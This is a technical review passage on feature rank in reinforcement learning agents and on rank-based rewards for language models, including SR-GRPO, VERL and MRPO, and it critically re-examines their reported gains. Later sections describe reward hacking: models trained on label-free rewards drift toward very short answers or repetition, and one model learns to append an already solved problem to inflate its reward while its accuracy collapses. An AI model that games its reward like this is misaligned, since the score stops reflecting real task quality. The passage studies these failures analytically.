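Across 256 configurations on two games, ReLU networks with above-median rank had higher normalized scores than the rest, by 0.089 on Asterix and 1.146 on Gravitar. For networks with tanh, a smooth activation, the differences were 0.009 and 0.185. Gulcehre and colleagues call these differences treatment effects, but they come from sorting finished runs by rank. The researchers concede that other factors may drive both rank and score.

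They also found several ways to raise rank without raising returns:

- Replacing ReLU with tanh raised the final rank by about 67.
- A contrastive loss with a large weight prevented the collapse of rank but lowered returns.
- Some agents continued learning from the play of a frozen copy of themselves, using actual returns instead of bootstrapped targets. Their rank rose and their performance still dropped.

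Agents trained to imitate recorded play had a much higher feature rank than DQN agents but lower returns, and their scores fell more when the images were shifted or rescaled.

Rank did track the stages of training within a DQN run. It dropped in the first few updates, rose while the agent learned complex behaviour, and in some runs collapsed again, often along with the returns. Li and colleagues found three similar phases in language model pretraining, except that their models kept improving during the final contraction.

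### PPO and the failure of clipping

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, trains the policy, a network that gives each action a probability. Like GRPO, it limits each update through the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)} .$$

Once $\rho$ rises above $1+\epsilon$ for a good action, or falls below $1-\epsilon$ for a bad one, that sample stops contributing to the gradient. This clipping is meant to keep the new policy within a "trust region" around the old one.

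In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robots, using both ReLU and tanh activations for the robots. They counted the directions needed to hold 99% of the sum of squared singular values. Because the values are squared, one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.1 give a count of 1, compared with 99 under Kumar and colleagues' measure.

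The policy's rank eventually declined in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot tasks. Making more passes over each batch of experience sped up the decline, and performance also collapsed in three games and on three robots. By then nearly all the units in a ReLU policy were dead. The policy gave the same, nearly uniform action probabilities in every state, and it could not recover.

Clipping doesn't stop this because it acts on each state separately, while with collapsed features an update on one state also changes the policy in others. Moalla and colleagues show this with a policy that has two actions and a single feature. Suppose the feature is 1 in state $x$ and 3 in state $y$, both actions start at a probability of 0.5, and $\epsilon=0.1$. Clipping should stop the first action's probability from rising above 0.55. Updates from $x$ alone can raise the difference between the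 two output weights to 0.2, where $x$ reaches this limit. In $y$, the feature multiplies that difference by 3, so the action's probability rises to 0.65 and the ratio to 1.29. If the features of $x$ and $y$ were perpendicular, updating the output weights on $x$ would not affect $y$.

In the Atari runs, the ratios went far outside the limits around the time of the collapse, when the rank was in single digits. When the rank was high, it did not correlate significantly with how far outside the limits the ratios went.

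Moalla and colleagues then tried Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), which penalizes the squared change in the last hidden layer's values, before the activation function, since the current batch was collected:

$$L_{\text{PFO}}=\mathbb E\sum_t\big\lVert\phi_\theta(S_t)-\phi_{\text{old}}(S_t)\big\rVert^2 .$$

PFO raised rank, reduced the number of dead units and eliminated the performance collapse on the Atari games Phoenix and NameThisGame. It limits feature drift and contains no term for rank, so the experiment shows that limiting drift helps, but the higher rank may be a by-product. Two other interventions show more clearly that rank and returns do not always rise together. Changing how the optimizer averages past gradients raised rank on Atari but did not reliably prevent collapse. Sharing layers between the policy and value networks reduced the highest ranks on the same two games but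 improved the worst runs. On Gravitar, where rewards are sparse, sharing layers caused a complete collapse.

### Walking robots: features, weights and Jacobians

Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, studied PPO policies for two four-legged robots, Spot and ANYmal-D, and a humanoid, H1. They distinguish three objects whose effective rank one can compute from singular values:

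- the feature matrix, which describes how the representation varies between states;
- the weight matrices, which limit what later layers can represent;
- the policy's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each action with respect to each observed quantity, which describes how many independent ways the actions respond to small changes.

Weight matrices can keep a high rank while the features collapse. The paper tabulates only the feature and Jacobian ranks, and a higher feature rank did not always come with a higher Jacobian rank. SimBa, an architecture with normalization and skip connections, had a feature rank 17 to 24 higher than plain networks on all three robots, but on Spot its average Jacobian rank was nearly the same, at 9.77 compared with 9.85 for plain networks.

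The architectures differed when Tommaselli and colleagues separated states with most feet in the air from states with most feet on the ground. SimBa's Jacobian rank was 1.36 higher with the feet in the air, compared with 0.11 higher for plain networks. This result depends on how the observations are scaled, because in raw units the differences were 0.30 and −0.08, and the gap between the architectures was no longer significant.

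In the robot runs, doubling the passes over each batch raised feature rank by 10% to 35% in all five network configurations, while the reward for a regular gait fell in four of them. Moalla and colleagues saw rank fall with the same change. The robot runs used different networks and a different measure of rank. They were also much shorter, at about 40,000 gradient steps, so they may have ended before any collapse.

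The supplementary results include a test of PFO on flat ground, with five runs per entry:

| Robot and network | Feature rank | With PFO | Reward | With PFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot, plain | 48.6 | 51.0 | 316.7 | 300.9 |
| Spot, SimBa | 70.2 | 110.4 | 371.0 | 376.3 |
| ANYmal-D, plain | 45.3 | 59.0 | 23.26 | 23.30 |
| ANYmal-D, SimBa | 66.9 | 123.0 | 24.12 | 24.31 |
| H1, plain | 33.7 | 47.0 | 32.22 | 33.08 |
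| H1, SimBa | 66.7 | 91.7 | 35.33 | 34.27 |

Rank rose in every row, by as much as 84%, but reward changed by no more than 5% in either direction. None of these policies was close to collapse, so there was no collapse for PFO to correct.

Across ten policies, those with a higher Jacobian rank also moved with less jitter in simulation (rank correlation −0.65). This correlation mostly reflects the difference between SimBa and plain networks, since the correlations within each architecture were −0.10 and +0.40.

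Two other recent papers report better returns without isolating the effect of spread. In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO's return increases with rank for agents with 16 to 64 features, but rank appears to be a design setting, so the result concerns the effect of giving an agent more capacity. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) reports higher returns from changing the form of the features and uses feature rank as one of several diagnostics.

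### What carries over to language models

Two of the main causes of collapse in these agents are weak or absent in language models. GRPO has no value network and rewards complete responses, which is closer to the training on actual returns that prevented rank loss in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. Dead units also matter less in a transformer, because its hidden state is a running sum over layers and a dead unit removes only its own contribution. Moalla and colleagues tested neither transformers nor networks with normalization layers. Tommaselli and colleagues removed the skip connections from SimBa networks of three sizes. In a single run of the largest, feature rank dropped from 79.2 to 6.4 and reward from 360.5 to 255.6. The two smaller networks were hardly affected.

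The amount of training differs too. A standard Atari run in Moalla and colleagues' study takes at least half a million gradient steps from random weights, whereas Tülu 3.1 had lost some of its rare solutions after 2,400 steps of RLVR. A pretrained model starts with features that already support many tasks, and it is far larger than the networks that lost capacity in Lyle and colleagues' digit experiment. Ye and colleagues cite a finding that a model reasons almost as well as after full training if only the largest singular component of each RLVR weight update is kept and scaled up to the size of the full update. RLVR may therefore mostly adjust existing abilities, although even a rank-1 update can reshape the spectrum of the hidden states.

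The clipping problem could also arise in GRPO, which clips the same ratio. When an update in context $x$ changes the output layer, the logits in context $y$ change in proportion to $h_x^\top h_y$. This product includes the mean that hidden states share, so two contexts can interfere even if effective rank is high after subtracting the mean. The closest parallel so far is the smaller web agent of Gan and colleagues, which lost both rank and success at the middle learning rate. At the highest learning rate, the agent failed completely even though its rank was higher than at the start, so monitoring for a drop in rank would have missed the worse failure.

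Preventing a near-total collapse gave the clearest gains in the agents' returns, while raising an already healthy rank did little. Tülu 3.1's representations contracted gradually under RLVR, but its score at 16 attempts per problem improved, which is not how a collapsing agent behaves. The agent experiments therefore give little reason to expect that rewarding rank would improve a language model that is not close to collapse.

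## Rewarding language models with a frozen model's stable rank

SR-GRPO, Tang and Yang's method, has a frozen copy of the language model read each response and uses the stable rank of the copy's hidden states as the reward. This is the most indirect of the three ways a score based on hidden states can act on a model. The trained models did somewhat better on reasoning benchmarks, but much of the gain comes from a handful of questions, and the score may reflect things other than how spread out the hidden states are.

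### Three routes from a score to a model

Let $S_\theta(x,y)$ be the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, taken from the hidden states of a model with weights $\theta$. If the same model also writes the responses, with probabilities $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the gradient of its average score has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[S_\theta(x,y)\big]=\mathbb E\big[S_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta S_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

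The first part makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second changes the hidden states that the model computes for a given response. The three routes differ in how they treat these parts:

- A frozen copy scores the text. Its weights never change, so the second part is zero, and the trained model can raise its reward only by writing different text.
- The trained model's own hidden states supply a reward. GRPO treats the reward as a plain number and so ignores the second part, but the same text can get a different score as the weights change.
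- The score is a term in the loss, as in I-STAR, and its gradient flows through the hidden states. Training can then reshape them even if the text stays the same.

SR-GRPO computes its reward from the hidden states of a frozen copy, while ReLaX, VERL and MRPO use those of the model being trained. A rising reward under SR-GRPO therefore shows only that the text has changed. The trained model's hidden states could spread out or contract without affecting the score of any given text.

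### The algorithm

SR-GRPO needs prompts but no correct answers or human ratings. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model samples eight responses to a prompt.
2. The frozen copy reads each response and computes the last layer's hidden states, which form the rows of a matrix $H_i$.
3. The reward $r_i$ is the stable rank of $H_i$, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them.
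4. GRPO standardizes the eight rewards into advantages and updates the model, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Tang and Yang trained two small models on prompts from SmolTalk2, a collection of chat data. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model, for 300. Both runs used LoRA, so switching off the update restores the original model, and no second copy is needed in memory.

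Freezing the scorer is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task. This makes sense because a model that scored its own text could raise its reward by changing the spectrum of its hidden states, without changing any token probabilities. But the model can still learn to write text that the frozen copy scores highly even if the text is no better.

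The paper lists the strength of the drift penalty as 0.01 in the main text but 0.04 in the appendix. It is also inconsistent about whether $H_i$ includes the prompt's tokens, which affects how the score treats very short answers.

### Judging finished responses

Before using stable rank as a reward, Tang and Yang used RewardBench to test whether it could identify the better of two responses. RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. A scorer is correct when it gives the preferred response the higher score, so guessing yields 50%. The table compares stable rank with three ways of prompting the same model to judge responses: a grade from 1 to 5, a direct comparison of the two responses, and the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a response is good.

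| Model | Stable rank | Probability of "Yes" | Comparison | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66.96% | 65.57% | 47.12% | 38.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.36% | 58.14% | 56.65% | 56.37% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 70.87% | 66.27% | 62.11% | 42.44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 75.95% | 65.85% | 53.46% | 37.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.04% | 78.02% | 71.98% | 83.70% |

Stable rank has the highest average for every model, which is remarkable given that it requires neither training nor asking the model to judge the responses. But two of the baselines are at a disadvantage. The direct comparison counts as correct only if the model picks the right response in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. Grades from 1 to 5 often tie, which probably explains why some models score well below 50%. For Qwen3-8B, the strongest model, asking for a grade works almost as well as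 stable rank.

Accuracy also varies widely between categories, which the averages don't show. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, stable rank gives the right response the better score in only 43.90% of the safety pairs. With Phi-3.5-mini, its accuracy on mathematics is 54.59%, compared with 97.09% for the probability of "Yes".

In a second test, the model wrote several answers to each benchmark question, and Tang and Yang kept the one with the highest stable rank. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of science, general knowledge and mathematics questions, with 16 answers to choose from:

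| Model | Random choice | Highest stable rank | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 36.3% | 41.0% | 4.7 | 13.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 34.7% | 38.7% | 4.0 | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.8% | 26.5% | 6.7 | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.8% | 60.7% | 2.9 | 5.0% |

Choosing answers by stable rank also beat choosing at random on average for all four models, with either 4 or 8 answers to choose from. This is the paper's best evidence that the score contains some information about correctness.

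The abstract overstates the effect. It reports an average improvement of "11.3 percentage points" over greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. That figure fits the relative gains, but the gains in percentage points are only about 3 to 6. Some of the improvement also comes from sampling answers rather than from selecting them by stable rank. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the DeepSeek model scored 43.6% with greedy decoding, 55.1% with a randomly chosen answer and 59.7% with the answer of highest stable rank, so sampling accounts for 11.5 of the 16.1 points gained.

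### What the training achieved

According to the abstract, SR-GRPO raised the scores of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by 10% in STEM and by 19% in mathematics. These percentages match a comparison with the same model trained on a learned reward model, which predicts human preferences. The gain over the untrained model is smaller:

| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | STEM | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 28.0% |
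| Trained with a learned reward model | 31.4% | 27.3% |
| Trained with SR-GRPO | 34.5% | 32.4% |

SR-GRPO improved the original model by 1.2 points on STEM and 4.4 on mathematics. Training with the learned reward model made the original model worse, and on STEM that decline accounts for 1.9 points of the 3.1-point gap between the two methods.

The mathematics average gives equal weight to benchmarks of very different sizes. The model solved one of the 30 questions in AIME 2025 before training and four afterward. On the 40 questions in AMC 2023, it went from 14 correct to 15. These four additional correct answers account for about 3.1 points of the 4.4-point gain in the average.

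Chance could easily produce such changes. The model solved one AIME question before training and four afterward. If the four include the original one, three results changed, and three random changes would all be improvements one time in eight. The paper's best-of-N results show how noisy AMC scores are. Choosing randomly among Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's answers got 11 questions right with 4 answers per question, 10 with 8, and 16 with 16. Having more answers doesn't improve a random choice, so this six-question spread is noise, and it is much larger than the one-question gain from training. Tang and Yang report neither repeated runs nor error bars.

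They also report improvements in open-ended chat. Both trained models descend from Qwen, so it is unknown whether the method works on other families.

### How much depends on the choice of measure

If spread itself made responses good, other measures of spread should also recognize good responses. With Qwen3-8B they mostly do not:

| Measure | Average | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Hard chat | Chat |
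|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 84.04% | 84.34% | 88.41% | 76.20% | 84.02% | 87.23% |
| Directions holding 95% of the variance | 61.91% | 27.96% | 70.02% | 45.45% | 74.90% | 91.23% |
| Effective rank | 54.50% | 12.75% | 76.12% | 36.40% | 59.51% | 87.72% |

Effective rank has an average accuracy of 54.50%, close to chance, but on mathematics it is higher for the wrong response in about 87% of the pairs. Choosing the response with the lower effective rank would therefore beat stable rank in this category, as long as ties are rare.

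Response length could explain the reversal, because longer responses can reach a higher effective rank and rejected solutions may be longer than preferred ones. A scorer that always picks the shorter response would be a useful control.

Stable rank differs from effective rank in its sensitivity to the largest singular value. Tang and Yang attribute stable rank's success to its use of all the singular values, but that can't be the reason, since effective rank uses them all too.

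Accuracy also depends on the layer, and is near 50% in early and middle layers and high only in the last few. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, the appendix reports 95–98% on mathematics at layer 27, while the table for the final layer gives 66.44%. If the numbering starts at zero, layer 27 is the final layer and the two figures contradict each other. If it starts at one, moving a single layer changes accuracy by about 30 points.

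The wording around the prompt changes overall accuracy by at most 3 points, but some categories vary more. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scores 68.46% when the labels are "Question" and "Answer" and 52.80% when they are "User" and "Assistant". The training reward uses the model's chat template, which resembles the second format.

Cutting each prompt and response to 128 tokens in total lowers the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 84.04% to 62.59%. More than half of the drop comes from code, where accuracy falls from 88.41% to 24.80%. Missing information alone would push accuracy towards 50%, not below it. Ties may explain the lower figure, because correct and faulty programs that are identical up to the cut get the same score, and neither wins. Truncation lowers accuracy less outside code, and a limit of 512 tokens barely lowers it at all.

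### A shared mean limits the score

The reward includes the hidden states' shared mean, which can dominate the result. Let $\mu$ be the mean of a response's $T$ hidden states, and let $s^2$ be their average squared distance from it. The sum of the squared singular values is

$$\lVert H\rVert_F^2=T\big(\lVert\mu\rVert^2+s^2\big).$$

The largest squared singular value is at least the sum of squared projections onto the direction of $\mu$, which is at least $T\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. It follows that

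$$\text{stable rank}\le 1+\frac{s^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose a response has $\lVert\mu\rVert^2=9$ and $s^2=1$. Its stable rank cannot exceed 1.11, even if the differences between its tokens are spread evenly over a thousand directions. If another response has exactly the same differences between tokens but $\lVert\mu\rVert^2=1$, its limit is 2, so it can score much higher.

For hidden states of equal length, the bound implies that stable rank is at most the inverse of their mean cosine similarity. A mean cosine of 0.5 limits stable rank to 2, and the mean of about 0.99 that Ethayarajh found between random words in GPT-2's last layer would limit it to 1.01. Rewarding the uncentred stable rank may therefore mostly penalise the cosine similarity between tokens. Recomputing the RewardBench results with the mean subtracted would show how much of the 84.04% comes from the spread around the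 mean.

### Brevity and vocabulary

Tang and Yang also correlated stable rank with 37 properties of the text, over all 5,970 responses in RewardBench. These are some of the rank correlations:

| Property of the response | Correlation with stable rank |
|---|---|
| Number of sentences | −0.368 |
| Variation in similarity between neighbouring sentences | −0.356 |
| Steady relevance to the prompt | 0.316 |
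| Number of tokens | −0.294 |
| Contains headers | −0.276 |
| Share of distinct words | 0.238 |
| Compressed size relative to original size | 0.233 |

They conclude that stable rank rewards dense, coherent writing and penalizes padding, but length alone could produce several of these correlations. Short texts repeat fewer words and compress less well, so their vocabulary looks richer and their content denser. The share of distinct words has a correlation of 0.238 with stable rank, which falls to 0.139 when the share is measured in windows of 100 tokens to reduce this bias. The raw number of distinct tokens correlates negatively with stable rank, at −0.286.

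A preference for brevity can be harmless or even useful. In one of the paper's examples, a response with high stable rank solves a problem about two cyclists and stops, while one with low stable rank reaches the same distance and then keeps reconsidering it. In another, the response with low stable rank repeats "Image >" until it ends. The repeated tokens have similar hidden states, so the largest squared singular value makes up most of the sum of squares, which keeps the stable rank low.

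Training could exploit the preference. If the matrix contains only the response's tokens, a one-token answer has a stable rank of exactly 1, the lowest possible value, which protects against extremely short answers. If the matrix also contains the prompt's tokens, this protection is lost because an almost empty answer scores about the same as the prompt alone.

### Five other rewards without labels

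Other rewards that need no correct answers have looked good at first and then failed. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five of them by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems:

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | the most common answer among the samples | gradual decline |
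| Self-certainty | next-token probabilities far from uniform | gradual decline |
| Probability | a high product of all token probabilities | very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | a high average log-probability | repetition |
| Token-level entropy | low uncertainty about each next token | repetition |

The failures follow from the formulas. Each extra token multiplies the product of probabilities by a number below 1, so the product favors short answers. An average doesn't have this bias, but a model can raise it by repeating text it can easily predict.

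Training with majority voting at first matched training with the correct answers on three sets of competition problems, but later accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the drift penalty and the number of responses per problem, and in nearly all settings this only changed how soon accuracy fell. Even the most stable combination collapsed after around 1,000 steps. They conclude that collapse is inevitable for rewards of this kind, although training with self-certainty did not collapse within one pass through the data, whatever the number of responses.

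They explain the pattern by a process they call sharpening. For a fixed reward $r$ and a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With majority voting, $r$ is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for all others, so the odds of that answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. If the resulting model supplies the votes and the reference for the next round, and $\beta=1$, a leading answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds, whether or not it is correct. In practice, a single update covers only part of each step. When He and colleagues trained separately on each of 25 problems, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward, the model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

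Sharpening did less damage when the model trained on few problems. Training on 32 or 128 problems left the model stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. Even training on 32 problems for which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong improved its results on other problems, which supports using these rewards to adapt a model to a small set of test questions.

### Whether stable rank would fail too

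The sharpening argument concerns rewards that rise with the trained model's own confidence, so that each update strengthens the next. It does not apply directly to SR-GRPO, because a frozen copy gives a text the same stable rank however confident the trained model becomes. Repetition also tends to lower stable rank, so the failure seen with the two entropy rewards is less likely.

But a reward can fail without this feedback loop. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with self-certainty as the only reward, and compared a frozen scorer with one that changed with the model. Near step 100, the model with the frozen scorer learned to append an extra, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its reward, but its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Training with the changing scorer remained stable.

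This is the closest test of the reason Tang and Yang give for freezing, and the result is the opposite of what they would expect. Because a frozen scorer doesn't change, a model can keep learning to exploit its errors. Zhao and colleagues also tried the third route, putting self-certainty directly into the loss, which raised accuracy at first and then led to collapse. Self-certainty measures confidence rather than geometry, so stable rank could behave differently. Letting the scorer change doesn't guarantee stability either, because a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Zhao and colleagues' original settings collapsed at the very start of training.

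The drift penalty offers SR-GRPO little protection. After GRPO's standardization, even tiny differences in stable rank can become a one-unit difference in advantage. In the formula for the best policy, that difference multiplies the odds of a response by $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, when $\beta=0.04$, and by $e^{100}$ when $\beta=0.01$. If training continued long enough, the penalty would allow an extreme preference for high-scoring text. He and colleagues found that a penalty with $\beta=0.005$ delayed the collapse of majority voting by only about 40 steps. They attribute this to the changing reward, but a penalty this weak would hardly restrain a model with a fixed reward either.

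The short runs and the low learning rate of $10^{-6}$ may have done more to keep SR-GRPO stable. He and colleagues also trained both of the SR-GRPO models with majority voting. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached the maximum reward by step 180, while the DeepSeek model stayed stable. The DeepSeek model's 300 steps under SR-GRPO are therefore weak evidence about the reward's safety. The Qwen model's 400 steps are better evidence, although LoRA and different data make the two experiments hard to compare. Both SR-GRPO runs ended well before step 1,000, when the most stable majority-voting run collapsed.

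No independent group appears to have replicated SR-GRPO. The closest later work, *Right Makes Might* (2026), rewards similarity instead of spread. It gives correct responses a higher reward when their hidden states at one particular position resemble each other. A model could satisfy both rewards at once, because the hidden states of the tokens within each response can spread widely even if the responses are similar at that position. The paper also cites a finding that a linear probe on hidden states predicts reward nearly as well as a full reward model. Hidden states thus contain much more information about quality than a single ratio of singular values does, but fitting such a probe requires the labels that SR-GRPO was designed to avoid.

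## Rewarding the hidden states of the model being trained

SR-GRPO does not use the hidden states of the model being trained in its reward. VERL, MRPO and ReLaX, as described in their papers, do score those hidden states and combine the score with a reward for correct answers. Two other methods pull the hidden states of different responses together instead of spreading them out. Most of these runs improved accuracy, but the rank reward accounts for little of MRPO's gain, and ReLaX collapses without its safeguards.

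MRPO, ReLaX and both clustering methods use the last layer. In a transformer, later tokens attend to vectors from earlier layers, not to the last layer's output. A token's last-layer state therefore affects only the prediction of the next token. A last-layer response matrix records many such predictions, and a wide spread in it need not mean more varied reasoning.

### VERL: effective rank and how fast it changes

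VERL stands for Velocity-Exploiting Rank Learning. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, compute the effective rank of a response's hidden states and follow how it changes along the response. They call the change in effective rank its velocity, and the change in velocity its acceleration. If the effective rank is 10, 16, 20 and 22 after four equal stretches of text, the velocities are 6, 4 and 2, and the acceleration is −2 both times. (VERL also smooths these differences.)

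Huang and colleagues treat effective rank as a measure of exploration and velocity as a measure of exploitation, meaning the refinement of a line of reasoning. In outline, VERL replaces the usual advantage $\hat A$ with

$$\hat A'=\hat A+wE+(1-w)V ,$$

where $E$ comes from effective rank, $V$ from velocity, and the acceleration determines the weight $w$. The hidden states come from the responses that the model writes during training, so the scorer changes with the model. But the score enters as a plain number, and no gradient flows through the hidden states. It also enters after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation, so the bonus keeps its size even when all responses in a group are correct.

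Huang and colleagues give a weak reason for rewarding both effective rank and velocity. They infer that training can improve both at once because the correlation between them is close to zero, but a correlation among existing responses does not show what happens when training changes either quantity. According to *Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, high effective rank and high velocity sometimes accompany errors, while acceleration consistently separates right from wrong responses. VERL thus uses acceleration, the most informative of the three, only to set the weights.

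VERL improved pass@1 and pass@$k$ with Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and it worked with both PPO and GRPO. The most prominent figure, a gain of 21.4 points on the Gaokao 2024 exam, is the largest among many combinations of model and benchmark, so it is not a good estimate of the typical gain.

### MRPO: a bonus for correct answers only

Wang and colleagues restrict the geometric reward to correct answers. Their method, Manifold-Reshaping Policy Optimization, gives response $y$ the reward

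$$R(y)=\begin{cases}1+0.5\,\rho(y)&\text{if the answer is correct}\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\rho(y)$ is the lowest effective rank in any window of 64 tokens, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A wrong answer can never earn more than a correct one, however widely its hidden states spread.

Suppose four of eight responses are correct, with $\rho$ equal to 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Their advantages are 0.87, 0.96, 1.04 and 1.13, and the wrong responses get −1.00, so the advantages depend mostly on correctness. If all eight are correct and each of these values of $\rho$ occurs twice, the advantages run from −1.34 to +1.34, and training makes half of the correct responses less likely. Wang and colleagues trained on about 3,000 problems that the model had failed to solve with greedy decoding, so groups with eight correct responses were probably rare at first.

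A rank computed over the whole response gives long responses an advantage. Taking the minimum over windows removes that advantage but creates a smaller bias toward short responses, because a longer response has more windows and so more chances of a low value. If the values were independent and normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, the expected minimum would be 8.5 for ten windows and 7.5 for a hundred. MRPO's responses were about as long as plain GRPO's.

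Wang and colleagues do not make clear which model's hidden states MRPO scores. The main text defines the matrix with the hidden states of the model being trained, but the appendix mentions a "remote reward model". In OpenRLHF, the software they used, this is normally a separate server that receives finished text, so it would have to run its own model to compute hidden states. MRPO may therefore use a frozen scorer, as SR-GRPO does.

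Scoring responses with the model being trained makes a difference mainly when weight changes alter which texts score higher. GRPO compares responses that the same weights produced, so if a weight change raised the rank of every response's hidden states equally, the responses would stay in the same order and their advantages would barely change.

To justify the reward, Wang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts correctness from effective rank and token entropy. The coefficient on rank was positive and significant for three Qwen3 models, while entropy was significant for only one. They conclude that reasoning capacity is "fundamentally a geometric property". But the regression leaves out response length and problem difficulty. Tang and Yang's test of effective rank on mathematics also did not control for length, and its result was in the opposite direction.

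### What MRPO's ablation shows

MRPO has two parts. Before reinforcement learning, the model trains on 10,000 special solutions, which are the subject of the next subsection. The ablation tests the two parts separately on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with one greedy answer per problem:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH, hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 33.3% | 84.8% | 42.6% | 14.9% | 44.5% |
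| GRPO | 46.7% | 36.7% | 87.6% | 42.1% | 16.8% | 46.0% |
| GRPO with rank reward | 50.0% | 30.0% | 89.6% | 42.3% | 15.9% | 45.6% |
| Starting data only | 53.3% | 36.7% | 86.2% | 41.4% | 13.0% | 46.1% |
| Starting data and GRPO | 53.3% | 43.3% | 87.8% | 42.9% | 17.6% | 49.0% |
| Both parts (MRPO) | 56.7% | 43.3% | 88.8% | 43.0% | 17.4% | 49.8% |

The rank reward lowers the mean by 0.4 points without the starting data and raises it by about 0.9 points with the data. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem changes the score on that set by 3.3 points and the mean by 0.67 points. MRPO solves one more AIME problem than the run without the rank reward, which accounts for most of the gain.

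The effect is even smaller when averaged over repeated runs. Wang and colleagues trained MRPO with two more random seeds, which averaged 48.6% and 49.4% over the five benchmarks. The run in the table is the best of the three. All three runs together average 49.3%, only 0.3 points above the single run without the rank reward. The starting data, by contrast, adds 3.0 points to plain GRPO.

The rank reward helped most on MATH-500, where it raised the number of problems solved by ten without the starting data and by five with it. Across the three seeds, the gain with the starting data shrinks to two problems. These numbers do not support the paper's claim that both parts are "indispensable".

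Other comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the rank reward. MRPO reached a pass@32 of 89.1% on AIME 2024 and 83.1% on AIME 2025, and its responses had a higher effective rank than those of plain GRPO, but both comparisons change the starting data as well as the reward. MRPO also beats Qwen3-32B by 23.4 points on AIME 2024, but the 4B model was already 13.4 points ahead before any of this training.

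### Spectral Orthogonal Exploration

The starting data comes from a method that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Student Guides Teacher*, developed to help a model out of a wrong line of reasoning. A stronger model, the teacher, first writes a solution that turns out to be wrong. The method cuts this solution at the start of a step and then proceeds as follows:

1. The teacher samples eight continuations. Their hidden states have mean $\mu$, and their principal directions form the columns of a matrix $U$.
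2. A weaker model from another family, the student, writes eight candidate phrases of eight tokens each.
3. The teacher reads each phrase, which gives a hidden state $z$ and the score
$$\Omega=\frac{\lVert(I-UU^\top)(z-\mu)\rVert}{\lVert z-\mu\rVert}.$$
4. The phrase with the highest score goes into the text, and the teacher continues from there.

A score of 1 means the phrase lies entirely outside the directions of the teacher's own continuations. For MRPO, the teacher was Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the student was Gemma-3-4B. Wang and colleagues kept only correct solutions with high scores.

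The paper treats the high scores of the student's phrases as evidence that the student explores new directions, but a vector pointing in a random direction would score about 0.9986. This is because eight vectors span at most seven directions after their mean is subtracted, while the teacher's hidden states have 2,560 dimensions. The eight phrases in the paper's worked example score between 0.72 and 0.98, so they overlap with the teacher's directions more than random vectors would.

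The same example suggests that the method may work for a simpler reason, which is that some of the student's phrases hint at how to solve the problem. The teacher's continuations of a geometry problem nearly all begin with "Understand the configuration", while several of the student's phrases begin to set up coordinates. A hint to use coordinates can change the whole solution, although Wang and colleagues argue that eight tokens are too few to add much information to a context of thousands.

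Their ablation on AIME 2025 used problems that the teacher had failed with greedy decoding. With 16 attempts per problem, the teacher solved 35.3% without a phrase from the student, 58.8% with a randomly chosen phrase and 70.6% with the highest-scoring one, which correspond to 6, 10 and 12 of 17 problems. Adding a random phrase thus accounts for four of the six additional problems, and choosing the phrase by its geometric score accounts for the other two. Across three seeds, the result varied by two problems without a phrase and by one with the highest-scoring phrase.

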